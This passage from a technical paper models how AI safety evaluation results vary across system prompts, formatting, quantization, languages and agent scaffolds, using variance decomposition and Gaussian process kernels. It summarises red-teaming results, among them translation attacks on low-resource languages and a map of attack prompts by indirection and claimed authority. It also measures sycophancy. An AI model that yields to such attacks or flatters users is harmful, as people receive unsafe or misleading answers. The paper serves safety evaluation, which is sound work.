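The correlations come from the fitted exponential curves. Zhu and colleagues describe the range as the distance at which accuracy becomes effectively uncorrelated, although their curve still implies a correlation of 0.37 there. Similar prompts had similar accuracy, but the correlation faded almost four times as fast on two of the tasks as on the third, so an analyst should not reuse a range from one benchmark on another.

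These results may not carry over to safety, because they are task accuracies for a single model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The prompts had also survived optimization, which would usually have removed any small edit that ruined accuracy, so the data may contain fewer sharp drops than the full set of possible prompts.

The same paper reports an abrupt change in sycophancy, a behavior that matters for safety. Zhu and colleagues also used their method on a mental-health chatbot, testing edited versions of its system prompt on real users. In one round, a version that asked for brevity raised sycophancy from 2.72% of messages to 13.78%, while two other edits of the same parent prompt produced rates of 2.16% and 2.41%. Safety violations stayed low throughout, at 0.010% with the brevity prompt and 0.018% with the parent. A surrogate fitted to safety violations would not have revealed the jump in sycophancy,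 so evaluators need to check smoothness separately for each outcome.

A broader experiment suggests that many system prompts act more predictably. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, crossed 72 system prompts with 13 models. They describe refusals by two numbers from signal detection theory. Discriminability, $d'$, measures how well a model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, and the criterion, $c$, measures its reluctance to refuse anything. If $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, then

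$$\Phi^{-1}(H)=\frac{d'}{2}-c$$

Apart from a constant factor, this scale is close to the logit, so a prompt that shifts $c$ equally in every model has a nearly additive effect on the logits. Gupta and Tanwisuth found an average $c$ of 0.30 for prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 for prompts that stressed answering, and $c$ was higher under the second kind in all 13 models. If a model fails to refuse 10% of unsafe requests under the first kind of prompt, a shift of this size would raise that rate to about 15%. Effects on $d'$ were smaller, and their direction varied between models. The evidence is weakest for the three frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, which answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt.

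Two instructions can still interfere with each other. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) crossed neutral and security-oriented system prompts with neutral and security-framed user prompts, and measured recall, the share of positive cases that a model catches. Gemini 3 Flash had a recall of 52.8% when both prompts were neutral. The security-framed user prompt alone raised this to 67.4%, and the security-oriented system prompt alone raised it to 98.5%. A surrogate that adds the two effects on the logit scale would predict about 99% for the combination, but the model reached only 85.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar interaction.

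### Formatting and wording

The best-known evidence of erratic results comes from prompt formatting. In 2023, the FormatSpread study varied separators, casing and spacing without changing what the prompts meant. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats for LLaMA-2-13B, while the median spread for GPT-3.5 over 53 tasks was 6.4 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes later work on 20 models in which paraphrasing the instructions also changed the models' ranking, which suggests that the effect of wording depends on the model.

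Newer models are still sensitive to formatting. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between the examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) collected 140,000 responses from four models on seven tasks in five output formats, and found that sensitivity differed sharply between models. Much of the drop in scores came from answers that the scoring program could not parse. An evaluator can detect these failures and record them separately so that the surrogate does not count them as safe or unsafe behavior.

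All of these results concern accuracy, and *EvalSafetyGap* calls a comparable effect on safety scores a testable concern rather than a demonstrated one. Zhou and colleagues' five wordings provide a partial test. Total rates mostly changed little. Six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording were statistically significant. Five were decreases, and the other was an increase in GPT-4o-mini's unsafe rate from 7.6% to 13.5% with Chinese translation.

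Results for individual requests were far less stable than the total rates. For GPT-4o, 7% of the requests that were safe in the original wording became unsafe in at least one other, although its total rate never moved by more than 1.6 points. Zhou and colleagues repeated the original wording five times in two models and no verdicts changed, so the new failures came from the wording rather than chance. A surrogate is more likely to work for whole cells than for single requests, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel in the average.

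The wording of the judge's instructions can matter more than the wording of the requests. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), 12 versions of the judge's prompt produced harmful-response rates for DeepSeek V3 between 13.3% and 37.5%. Most of the variation came from surface phrasing, so keeping the judge fixed includes keeping the exact wording of its prompt fixed.

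### A map of failures

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim of smoothness. It maps how three models respond to attack prompts on a 25 by 25 grid, with one axis for how indirect the request is and the other for how much authority the speaker claims. Both axes describe the attack, not the deployment. For each model, a search algorithm used 15,000 queries to look for the most harmful response in each grid cell, and two judge models scored the responses from 0 to 1.

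The three maps look very different:

- Llama-3-8B has one broad plateau. The average score is 0.93, and 370 of the 394 filled cells exceed 0.5.
- GPT-OSS-20B has a fragmented map, with 146 of 227 filled cells above 0.5. The average is 0.73 and the standard deviation 0.33.
- GPT-5-Mini has a uniformly moderate map, with an average of 0.47 and no score above 0.50.

Munshi and colleagues conclude that model behavior forms smooth surfaces, but this contradicts their description of GPT-OSS-20B, in which safe and unsafe cells are intermixed and small changes can flip the model from one to the other. All three maps also have horizontal bands where the score changes abruptly at particular levels of authority. A stationary kernel with a long range would fit the plateau well and the fragmented GPT-OSS-20B map badly.

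Even the plateau is weak evidence about failure rates, because the algorithm kept only the worst result in each cell. For Llama-3-8B, 15,000 queries over 394 filled cells average about 38 attempts per cell. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of a near-maximal score, 98% of the cells would contain one. The map would then look uniformly dangerous even if failure rates varied considerably between cells.

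The scoring may also partly explain why GPT-5-Mini's map is flat. The score gives equal weight to the judges' votes and their stated probabilities, so a response that neither judge votes unsafe may be unable to score above 0.50, which is exactly the map's ceiling.

### Quantization

Quantization levels have an order, so they are a natural candidate for interpolation. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models of up to about 7 billion parameters in 51 combinations of model and format. The formats were the GGUF series, from full precision down to about 2 bits, and two separate 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Each combination answered 468 safety prompts. The table gives the largest change in refusal rate for any model in each format, as scored by a judge model.

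| Format | Approximate bits | Models tested | Largest change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 points |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 1.8 points |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 points |
| GGUF Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 points |

As the GGUF formats decreased in bits, refusal hardly changed down to about 4 bits, then deteriorated over the last two steps. A surrogate could represent this pattern by treating the formats as ordered levels and estimating the gaps between them. AWQ and GPTQ use about as many bits as Q4_K_M, but their largest changes were around 20 times as big. Ordering all eight formats by bit count would therefore put some of the safest versions next to the most damaged ones.

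The damage also depended on the model. With GPTQ, the study's direct measure of refusal fell by 68 points for llama3.2-1b and 12 points for mistral-7b. Ordinary quality checks would have missed most of these cases. In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, refusal fell by 12 to 68 points while text quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the original. The study did not test whether larger models lose refusals in the same way.

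### Languages

In 2023, translating harmful requests into languages with little training data produced a 79% success rate against GPT-4. The gap between these languages and those with plenty of training data has since closed for some models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) ran the same kind of test in ten languages on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, results for the two groups of languages differed by no more than 1%.

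Elsewhere, the largest jump is often between English and all other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts, and between 5 and 8 in each of five other languages. The sample is small, but *RedVox* (2026) found a similar pattern in eight speech systems, with unsafe rates of 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other languages. The rate was higher than in English for almost every system and language. In data like these, results from a tested non-English language predict those in an untested one better than English results do.

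Testing a model in major languages gives little information about its safety in the least-served ones. According to *LSR* (2026), a model that is 90% safe in English may comply with 45 to 65% of harmful requests across West African languages.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) comes closest to directly testing prediction for an untested level. It fits a statistical model to 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages, with separate terms for configuration robustness, prompt difficulty, language difficulty and the extra gap for a particular prompt in a particular language. The fitted model ranked an unsafe response above a safe one 94% of the time, and 87.5% for a language left out of the fit. However, good ranking does not guarantee accurate failure rates or intervals. The direction of the language effect also varied across configurations,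 22 of which were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data.

### Why results jump, and why they often don't

A single item either passes or fails, so its result cannot change gradually. Suppose item $i$ fails when a hidden safety margin $m_i$ falls below zero, and a new setting lowers every margin by $\delta$. The failure rate is then the share of items with $m_i<\delta$. If the margins are widely spread, a small change flips few items and the rate rises gradually. If many margins lie close together just above zero, the same change flips all of those items and the rate rises sharply.

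Dependence on a fixed refusal phrase could bunch the margins in this way. A model that opens nearly every refusal with the same words may lose many refusals together when something disrupts that pattern. Kadadekar's results fit this explanation: the more varied a quantized model's refusal openings became, the more refusals it lost, with a correlation of magnitude 0.78. The direction associated with refusal in the model's internal activations barely changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 in every quantized version tested. A threshold would produce this combination of a small internal change and a large behavioral one, although the study does not establish the cause.

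Triggers, such as the request for brevity in the chatbot's prompt, cause jumps because they are either present or absent. A provider's safety filter may work similarly. Weidener and colleagues gave the same reason code to 99.8% of Anthropic's strict refusals, which they take as a sign that the refusals come from a few standard templates instead of case-by-case reasoning. Such a filter could keep refusal rates steady across system prompts, then change them abruptly when the provider updates it. In the same study's data, Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% worse than earlier versions on an index of how well refusals separate risky requests from benign ones, so a new version's results may not be close to the old one's.

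Results are partly regular across configurations because cells that share a model run the same trained weights, or a rounded copy of them, and cells that share items have the same easy and hard cases. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 12 to 28% of requests, depending on the model, drew an unsafe response to at least one of five wordings. If the wordings had failed independently, the range would have been 26 to 58%, so the same requests tended to fail repeatedly. Part of this overlap may exist because three of the four rewritten versions used the same translation software.

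### Where interpolation is reasonable

Interpolation has the strongest support for temperature. Larsen found that an index of how consistently models treat the same prompt fell only from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. For the other factors, the case for interpolation depends on which levels the testers have already run. The table applies only if the remaining settings stay fixed, because interactions between factors can make a prediction unreliable even if it would be safe when only one factor changes.

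| Factor | Reasonable to interpolate | Better to run directly |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Between tested values from 0 to 1 | Values outside the tested range |
| Quantization | Between GGUF levels from 8 to about 4 bits | Every other method, and anything below 4 bits |
| System prompt | Between rewordings of the same instructions, once the model's sensitivity is known | Prompts that add an instruction or combine several |
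| Language | Between well-covered languages other than English | English, and languages with little training data |
| Scaffold | Only with runs that show how it interacts with the model and the benchmark | Any scaffold not yet tested |
| Model | Across other settings of a model already tested | Every new model or version |

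## A worked example with five models and four scaffolds

Scaffold and model are the hardest factors to interpolate, so they make a demanding test for a surrogate. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, by David Gringras, evaluated every combination of its models and scaffolds, so an analyst can hide any one result, predict it from the others and compare the prediction with the measured value.

### The experiment

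Gringras gave 2,617 items from four benchmarks to six models in four configurations, at temperature 0 wherever the provider allowed it. After exclusions, 60,112 scored trials remained. The configurations were:

- direct, a single call to the model with no scaffold;
- ReAct, in which the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over its own prompt;
- multi-agent, in which a second copy of the model criticizes the answer and the first copy may revise it once;
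- map-reduce, in which the model splits the item into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. A sycophancy test checks whether the model adopts the user's opinions, and XSTest and OR-Bench together check whether it refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The pooled safety rate is the share of items across all these tests that the model answered safely or correctly.

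Map-reduce lowered the pooled rate from 75.9% to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). ReAct and multi-agent each lowered it by 0.8 points. Gringras preregistered a prediction that scaffolds would not change TruthfulQA scores, but map-reduce lowered them by 19.3 points.

The table gives the pooled safety rates, calculated from each model's direct rate and the reported changes from it. It omits Gemini 3 Pro, whose pooled rate covers a different mix of items because the model has no valid sycophancy results. Each remaining cell has about 2,600 trials.

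| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 69.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 72.6% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 70.1% | 69.0% | 66.8% | 69.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 69.4% | 70.8% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 71.2% | 70.8% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Average | 73.7% | 73.3% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 71.3% |

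### Splitting the variation

Let $y_{ij}$ be the safety rate of model $i$ under scaffold $j$. It can be written as

$$y_{ij}=\bar y+a_i+b_j+r_{ij}$$

where $\bar y$ is the average of all 20 cells, $a_i$ is how far the model's average lies from it, and $b_j$ is the same for the scaffold. The remainder $r_{ij}$ is the interaction. Squaring each part and averaging over the 20 cells splits the variance between cells exactly.

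| Part | Variance (squared points) | Standard deviation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 22.8 | 4.8 points | 53% |
| Scaffold | 12.4 | 3.5 points | 29% |
| Interaction | 7.6 | 2.8 points | 18% |
| Total | 42.8 | 6.5 points | 100% |

Random error in the measured rates explains very little of the interaction. A rate of 71% estimated from 2,600 trials has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and noise of that size would produce an interaction variance of about 0.5, compared with the observed 7.6.

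Gringras reports that scaffolds explain 0.5% of the variance, while the table gives 29%, because the two percentages have different denominators. The 0.5% is a share of the variation between single trials. If a safe trial scores 100 and an unsafe one 0, a safety rate of 71% gives single trials a variance of about 2,050 squared points. The scaffolds' 12.4 squared points are 0.6% of that, close to the published figure, which also includes Gemini. Most of the rest comes from chance and differences between items. Averaging over 2,600 trials per cell reduces the 2,050 to about 0.8 but leaves the scaffolds' 12.4 unchanged.

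Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, described the same effect in baseball. Differences in players' skill explain very little of the outcome of a single at bat but matter a great deal over a season. A surrogate predicts the rates of whole cells, so the 29% is the relevant figure.

### Hiding one cell at a time

If there were no interaction, three averages would be enough to predict a hidden cell:

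$$\hat y_{ij}=\bar y_{i,\text{other scaffolds}}+\bar y_{\text{other models},j}-\bar y_{\text{other models, other scaffolds}}$$

Opus averages 84.1% under the three scaffolds other than map-reduce. The other four models average 64.1% with map-reduce and 70.6% without it. The prediction for Opus with map-reduce is therefore $84.1+64.1-70.6=77.6\%$, but the measured rate is 69.7%.

A Gaussian process with an additive kernel, which models the result as a sum of the factors' effects, would make almost the same prediction from this much data. The table gives the prediction for each of the five map-reduce cells when only that cell is hidden.

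| Model with map-reduce | Predicted | Measured | Measured minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.5% | 55.1% | −9.4 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 69.7% | −7.9 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.1% | 66.5% | +3.4 points |
| Mistral Large 2 | 61.5% | 66.8% | +5.3 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59.3% | 67.9% | +8.6 points |

These errors matter for decisions because an evaluator relying on the predictions would expect Opus to be about 18 points safer than Llama under map-reduce, when the measured difference is less than 2 points.

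The root-mean-square error over all 20 cells is 4.6 points. Predicting each cell from the same model's average under the other three scaffolds gives an error of 6.0 points, so the scaffold effects improve the predictions. Adding the effects on the logit scale instead of in percentage points raises the error slightly, to 4.9 points, so the change of scale does not remove the interaction.

The intervals would be less reliable than the predictions. If the additive model were correct, noise would be the only source of error, and the measured rate would fall within about 2.3 points of the prediction 95% of the time. Only 6 of the 20 cells are that close. A surrogate's kernel must allow for interaction, or its intervals will be far too narrow no matter how many trials each run contains.

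Without map-reduce, the remaining 15 cells are much more regular, and the typical error falls to 2.4 points. Predicting each cell from the same model's other two results lowers the error further, to 2.0 points, because the average effects of ReAct and multi-agent are so small that estimating them adds more error than it removes.

Hiding a single cell is also an easy test, because the other 19 remain available. A tester trying to save money might run every model directly and only one model under all four scaffolds. That takes 8 runs and leaves 12 cells to predict. If the tester uses GPT-5.2 to measure the scaffold effects, the typical error on those 12 cells is 5.1 points. If the tester uses Llama, the error is 8.4 points, because map-reduce barely affects Llama's pooled rate and the tester would miss the large drops in Opus and DeepSeek.

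### The missing answer options

Much of the damage from map-reduce occurs because the worker calls don't receive the answer options. BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test are multiple-choice, but each worker receives only its own sub-question. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found signs of answer options in 0 of 150 prompts for the first worker, 3 of 148 for the second and 5 of 125 for the third. The final call gets the options, but it combines answers that the workers produced without them.

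To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items on five models.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 94.5% | 78.5% | 93.0% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.0% | 50.5% | 70.5% | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 84.5% | 67.0% | 78.0% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 73.0% | 79.0% | 40% |
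| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.0% | 71.5% | 71.5% | 0% |

With the options restored, the average loss relative to the direct configuration fell from 17.3 to 7.0 points, and the range across models narrowed from 7.5–30.5 points to 1.5–10.5. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so the improvement may not come entirely from seeing them.

An analyst could therefore add a factor for whether every call in a scaffold sees the answer options. This factor becomes useful when a new scaffold joins the grid, such as map-reduce with options. For Opus, that scaffold behaves almost like the direct configuration, so grouping it with ordinary map-reduce because of its name would give a poor prediction. The factor would add no information within the original 20 cells, because only map-reduce hides the options there and the factor would duplicate its label.

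A small comparison with LangChain, a framework for building agents, supports describing scaffolds this way. On 50 BBQ items, DeepSeek's score fell 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce but only 4 with LangChain's version, in which the workers also receive the original question.

The new factor would still leave large differences between models. Restoring the options raised DeepSeek's score by 20 points but did not raise Llama's. Predicting each model's gain from the average of the other four would give about 8 points for DeepSeek and 13 for Llama. The surrogate would need an interaction between the model and the visibility of the options, and estimating it well for each model would require runs on that model.

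Such a factor is also hard to think of in advance. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier account of the study, Gringras describes discovering by accident that the options were missing while investigating why map-reduce scored so badly. Pilot trials can reveal this kind of problem if the evaluator also reads the prompts that reach each internal call.

Besides the options, a scaffold's instructions can affect results. Gringras also compared chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. Neutral instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Aggressive instructions to check for bias lowered it by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral, mostly because models answered "cannot be determined" when the passage contained the answer.

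### What the pooled rate conceals

Pooling four benchmarks makes the grid look more regular than it is. The multi-agent scaffold lowered the pooled rate by only 0.8 points, but that figure combines a drop of 7.6 points on BBQ with a rise of 4.1 on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek's best and worst scaffolds were 47.5 points apart.

Sycophancy is the clearest case. Map-reduce changed the average share of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.4 points, but Opus fell by 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and Llama rose by 18.8, from 11.0% to 29.8%. By the same split as before, the model accounts for 79% of the variance between the sycophancy cells, the scaffold for 0.5% and the interaction for 20%. Additive effects predict 52.5% for Opus with map-reduce and 7.7% for Llama, both off by more than 20 points. The typical error over the 20 cells is 8.5 points. With about 500 trials per cell, noise alone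 would produce a typical error of less than 3 points.

The gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores also depends on the benchmark and the model. Safety rates were higher in open-ended form by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. The sycophancy gap was 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 32.9 for Opus, a large enough difference to change which model scored best. A surrogate fitted to multiple-choice results could therefore rank the models wrongly for a product where users ask open-ended questions.

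The choice of scorer could also make scaffolds appear to have effects they don't have. An earlier version of the paper used keyword rules to detect refusals on XSTest and OR-Bench. When Gringras compared five exploratory findings under the keyword rules and under a judge model, four changed. For example, the keyword rules flagged 39.3% of a set of internal calls as leaking harmful information, while the judge flagged 4.4%. Scaffolded models tend to explain themselves at length, and the rules mistook long refusals for partial compliance. A surrogate fitted to the keyword scores would have carried this error to untested cells.

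### How far twenty cells can be trusted

The grid shows that interactions between model and scaffold can be much larger than the measurement error, but it is too small to show how large they usually are. Opus is much safer than the other four models and accounts for most of the variation between models. Dropping it lowers the model share of the variation from 53% to 11%, and raises the scaffold share from 29% to 47% and the interaction share from 18% to 42%. The typical error for a hidden cell barely changes, from 4.6 to 4.7 points, so it is the better figure to compare with other grids, although it depends heavily on whether the grid includes a scaffold like map-reduce.

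An evaluator who had tested only the direct, ReAct and multi-agent configurations would have had no warning of this. Predictions for hidden cells would have been accurate to about 2 points, which would have seemed good evidence that scaffolds hardly matter. But predicting each model's map-reduce result from its average over those three configurations would have given a typical error of 10 points. Checks on hidden cells, like other diagnostics, test a surrogate only on the kinds of levels already in the data.

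The grid varies only two factors, so it also gives no information about how temperature, quantization or language would change these interactions. Gringras wrote simple scaffolds for the study, and production systems may behave differently.

For a grid this small, running every cell with fewer trials is a better way to save money than predicting some of the cells. Running all 20 cells with 650 trials each instead of 2,600 would take a quarter of the trials and give each cell a standard error of about 1.8 points. Predicting a hidden cell from the 19 others, with 2,600 trials each, has an error of 4.6 points. A surrogate becomes worthwhile when there are too many cells to run even with few trials each, or when setting up each cell costs far more than running its trials.

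## Choosing a kernel for unordered settings and prompts

The effects of model and scaffold were not additive in the twenty-cell grid, so a surrogate for a larger grid needs a kernel that allows interactions but has few enough parameters to estimate from the available runs. The analyst has to choose how strongly the levels of each factor correlate and how to combine the factors.

### Correlations between the levels of one factor

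Let $T(a,b)$ be the correlation between levels $a$ and $b$ of one factor, with $T(a,a)=1$. The table gives the main options for a factor with six levels.

| Kernel | $T(a,b)$ for different levels | Parameters | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | $\rho$ | 1 | All levels are equally different |
| Group | $\rho_w$ within a group, $\rho_b$ between groups | 2 | Levels in the same group are more alike |
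| One column per level | $e^{-\theta_a-\theta_b}$ | 6 | Levels are more or less unusual, but form no clusters |
| Ordered | $e^{-(z_a-z_b)^2}$, with $z_1\le z_2\le\dots\le z_6$ | 5 | Levels lie on a line in a known order |
| Latent, two-dimensional | $e^{-\lVert \mathbf z_a-\mathbf z_b\rVert^2}$ | 9 | Levels differ in two hidden numerical properties |
| Unrestricted | a separate value for each pair | 15 | None about which levels are alike |
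| Distributional | $e^{-\gamma W^2(a,b)}$ | 1 | Levels with similar sets of results behave alike |

The unrestricted kernel has $m(m-1)/2$ parameters for $m$ levels, and the values of some limit the values of others. If scaffolds A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Software usually enforces these limits by placing the levels on a sphere and estimating the angles between them.

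The runs may provide very little information about each of these correlations. If testers run two scaffolds on the same five models and find a correlation of 0.6 between the results, the usual 95% interval for the true correlation is −0.60 to 0.97.

A common shortcut gives each level its own column of zeros and ones, then applies a kernel for numerical inputs. With a separate parameter for each column, this produces the third kernel in the table, which forces

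$$T(1,2)\,T(3,4)=T(1,3)\,T(2,4)$$

If scaffolds 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, and so do 3 and 4, then the correlation between 1 and 3 times the correlation between 2 and 4 must equal 0.81. The kernel therefore cannot represent two pairs of similar scaffolds when the pairs are only weakly correlated with each other. Carpintero Perez, Da Veiga and Garnier (2025), in *A reproducible comparative study of categorical kernels for Gaussian process regression*, point out that several published kernels reduce to this one.

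Group kernels represent clusters directly, by modeling each level's effect as a group effect plus an effect of its own. *Group kernels for Gaussian process metamodels with categorical inputs* (2018) developed them for a nuclear engineering simulator with a factor of more than 90 levels, where an unrestricted kernel would need over 4,000 correlations. On data with known groups, Carpintero Perez and colleagues found that these kernels clearly outperformed all the others. When the groups were unknown, they clustered levels by the distribution of their results, and group kernels still did best across many data sets. With only two or three runs per level, however, noise could easily put a level in the wrong cluster.

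The earlier evidence suggests grouping languages into English, other well-covered languages, and those with little training data. Scaffolds could be grouped by whether every internal call includes the answer options.

The latent kernel places each level at a point on a plane and estimates the positions from the runs. Six levels have 12 coordinates but only nine free parameters, because shifting or rotating the whole map leaves the distances unchanged. In one test from *A Latent Variable Approach to Gaussian Process Modeling*, with five levels and 70 runs, the median relative error was 0.015 for the latent kernel and 0.103 for the unrestricted one. A relative error of 0 is perfect, and always predicting the average gives 1. The test function suited the latent kernel because the levels differed only in one numerical coefficient.

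At most three points in a plane can be equally far apart, so the nine-parameter latent kernel, which places the levels in a plane, cannot represent six equally different levels. The shared kernel needs only one parameter to represent them.

For ordered levels, the formula that converts distance to correlation also matters. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between results at 16 and 8 bits, and also between results at 8 and 4 bits. The correlation between 16 and 4 bits is then 0.41 under the formula in the table, and 0.64 if the exponent uses plain distance instead of squared distance. A third version that Deng and Wu consider places the levels along an arc and gives 0.28. In their simulations, using the order generally made predictions more accurate than treating the levels as unordered.

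### Similarity measured from the results

*Distributional encoding for Gaussian process regression with qualitative inputs* (Da Veiga, 2025) describes each level by all the results observed at it, so there is no map to estimate. The distance $W$ between two levels is the root-mean-square gap between matching quantiles of their results. On a materials problem with factors of 10, 2 and 12 levels, distributional encoding was as accurate as a latent kernel and took much less computing. It can also handle a level with no runs in the main data if comparable results exist elsewhere, such as from a test that uses fewer resources.

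The method is risky when interactions are strong. Suppose scaffold A produces failure rates of 5% on one model and 30% on another, while scaffold B produces the reverse. Both scaffolds have the same set of failure rates, so the kernel gives them a correlation of 1 and the surrogate treats their differences on each model as noise. Sequential design adds to the risk, because a scaffold that testers have tried only on the safest models will look safe.

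### Do models and scaffolds have hidden coordinates?

*A Latent Variable Approach to Gaussian Process Modeling* gives a physical argument for latent positions. A category can affect a physics simulation only through numbers in the code, and often only a few combinations of those numbers matter. The paper's example is a beam with one of six cross-sections. Describing each shape might take 2,000 coordinates, but the bending depends on only one property, the moment of inertia. The latent kernel placed the six shapes in the right order and with nearly the right spacing without being given this property.

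The first premise holds for AI systems, since a model is a set of numerical weights and a scaffold is a program. To justify a two-dimensional map, the analyst also needs the second premise, that a few combinations account for most of the effect. Mechanics establishes this for beams, but no comparable theory does so for model weights or scaffold code.

The twenty-cell grid gives the second premise some support. The contrast between map-reduce and the average of the other three scaffolds accounts for 84% of the interaction variance, so one coordinate would capture most of the interaction between scaffolds and models. This is weak evidence, though, because any set of four scaffolds with one outlier would look nearly one-dimensional. A fifth scaffold would also have no position on the map until testers run it.

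When an analyst already knows which property matters, the paper recommends using it as an input instead of estimating a hidden one. In the paper's tests, this was slightly more accurate when there was one underlying variable and fewer than about 50 runs. With three or more underlying variables, the latent kernel did much better. On the materials problem, a surrogate using seven hand-picked atomic radii was far less accurate than a latent kernel that used only the names of the atoms. An analyst who adds the visibility of the answer options as a factor should therefore keep the scaffold's label as well, to capture whatever that property misses.

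### System prompts as text

An analyst can replace estimated positions with fixed ones, which Deng and Wu treat as a special case of the latent approach. For system prompts, an embedding model supplies the positions. If $\mathbf e_a$ is the embedding of prompt $a$, a suitable kernel for two different prompts is

$$T(a,b)=\alpha\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1-\cos(\mathbf e_a,\mathbf e_b)}{\ell}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the range, which varied almost fourfold between tasks in the semivariograms for system prompts, and $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1, caps the correlation between different prompts, however similar their texts are. The cap is needed because adding a short instruction may barely change a prompt's embedding but still change the model's behavior, as the request for brevity may have done in the mental-health chatbot. With $\alpha=0.8$ and $\ell=0.17$, two prompts at distance 0.1 have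 a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.56 without the cap.

Embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions or more, and six prompts are too few to determine which ones matter for safety. Using a single range for the whole embedding avoids the need to estimate this.

In the biology refusal rates, prompts affect some models more than others. The analyst could allow for this by merging model and prompt into a single factor with 30 levels, but a two-dimensional latent kernel for that factor would have 57 parameters and an unrestricted one 435. Adding an interaction term to the kernel needs fewer parameters, but it only captures how much prompt effects vary between models on average.

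### Multiplying or adding across factors

Let $T_j$ be the correlation for factor $j$. A product kernel multiplies these correlations, and an additive kernel takes a weighted sum:

$$k_{\text{prod}}(x,x')=\tau^2\prod_{j}T_j(x_j,x'_j),\qquad k_{\text{add}}(x,x')=\sum_{j}\sigma_j^2\,T_j(x_j,x'_j)$$

The product kernel allows interactions of every order, and the additive kernel allows none. A compromise adds pairwise interactions and a term for each individual cell:

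$$k(x,x')=\sigma_0^2+\sum_j\sigma_j^2T_j+\sum_{i<j}\sigma_{ij}^2T_iT_j+\delta^2\,\mathbb 1[x=x']$$

The constant $\sigma_0^2$ represents uncertainty about the grid's overall failure rate. The last term, which applies only when the two cells are the same, represents variation that we can't predict from any other cell.

The next table compares the three kernels on a grid with six factors. The first two use a correlation of 0.6 between different levels of each factor, and the additive kernel weights the factors equally. For the compromise kernel, we assign 10% of the variance to the overall rate, 50% to main effects, 30% to pairwise interactions and 10% to individual cells, and set $T_j$ to zero when the levels differ.

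| Factors that differ | Product | Additive | With pairwise interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Two cells drawn at random from the 7,200-cell grid differ in 4.6 factors on average, so the bottom rows describe most pairs. Suppose a run comes out one logit above the prior mean, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. For a cell that differs in all six factors, the product kernel raises the estimate by 0.04 logits ($0.6^6/1.1$), while the additive kernel raises it by 0.55. The additive kernel raises it more because 60% of its variance is common to the whole grid.

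The additive kernel's correlations are too high for safety results. With equal weights, neighbouring cells have a correlation of at least 0.83 unless different levels correlate negatively. The kernel's intervals would be too narrow, as they were in the twenty-cell grid.

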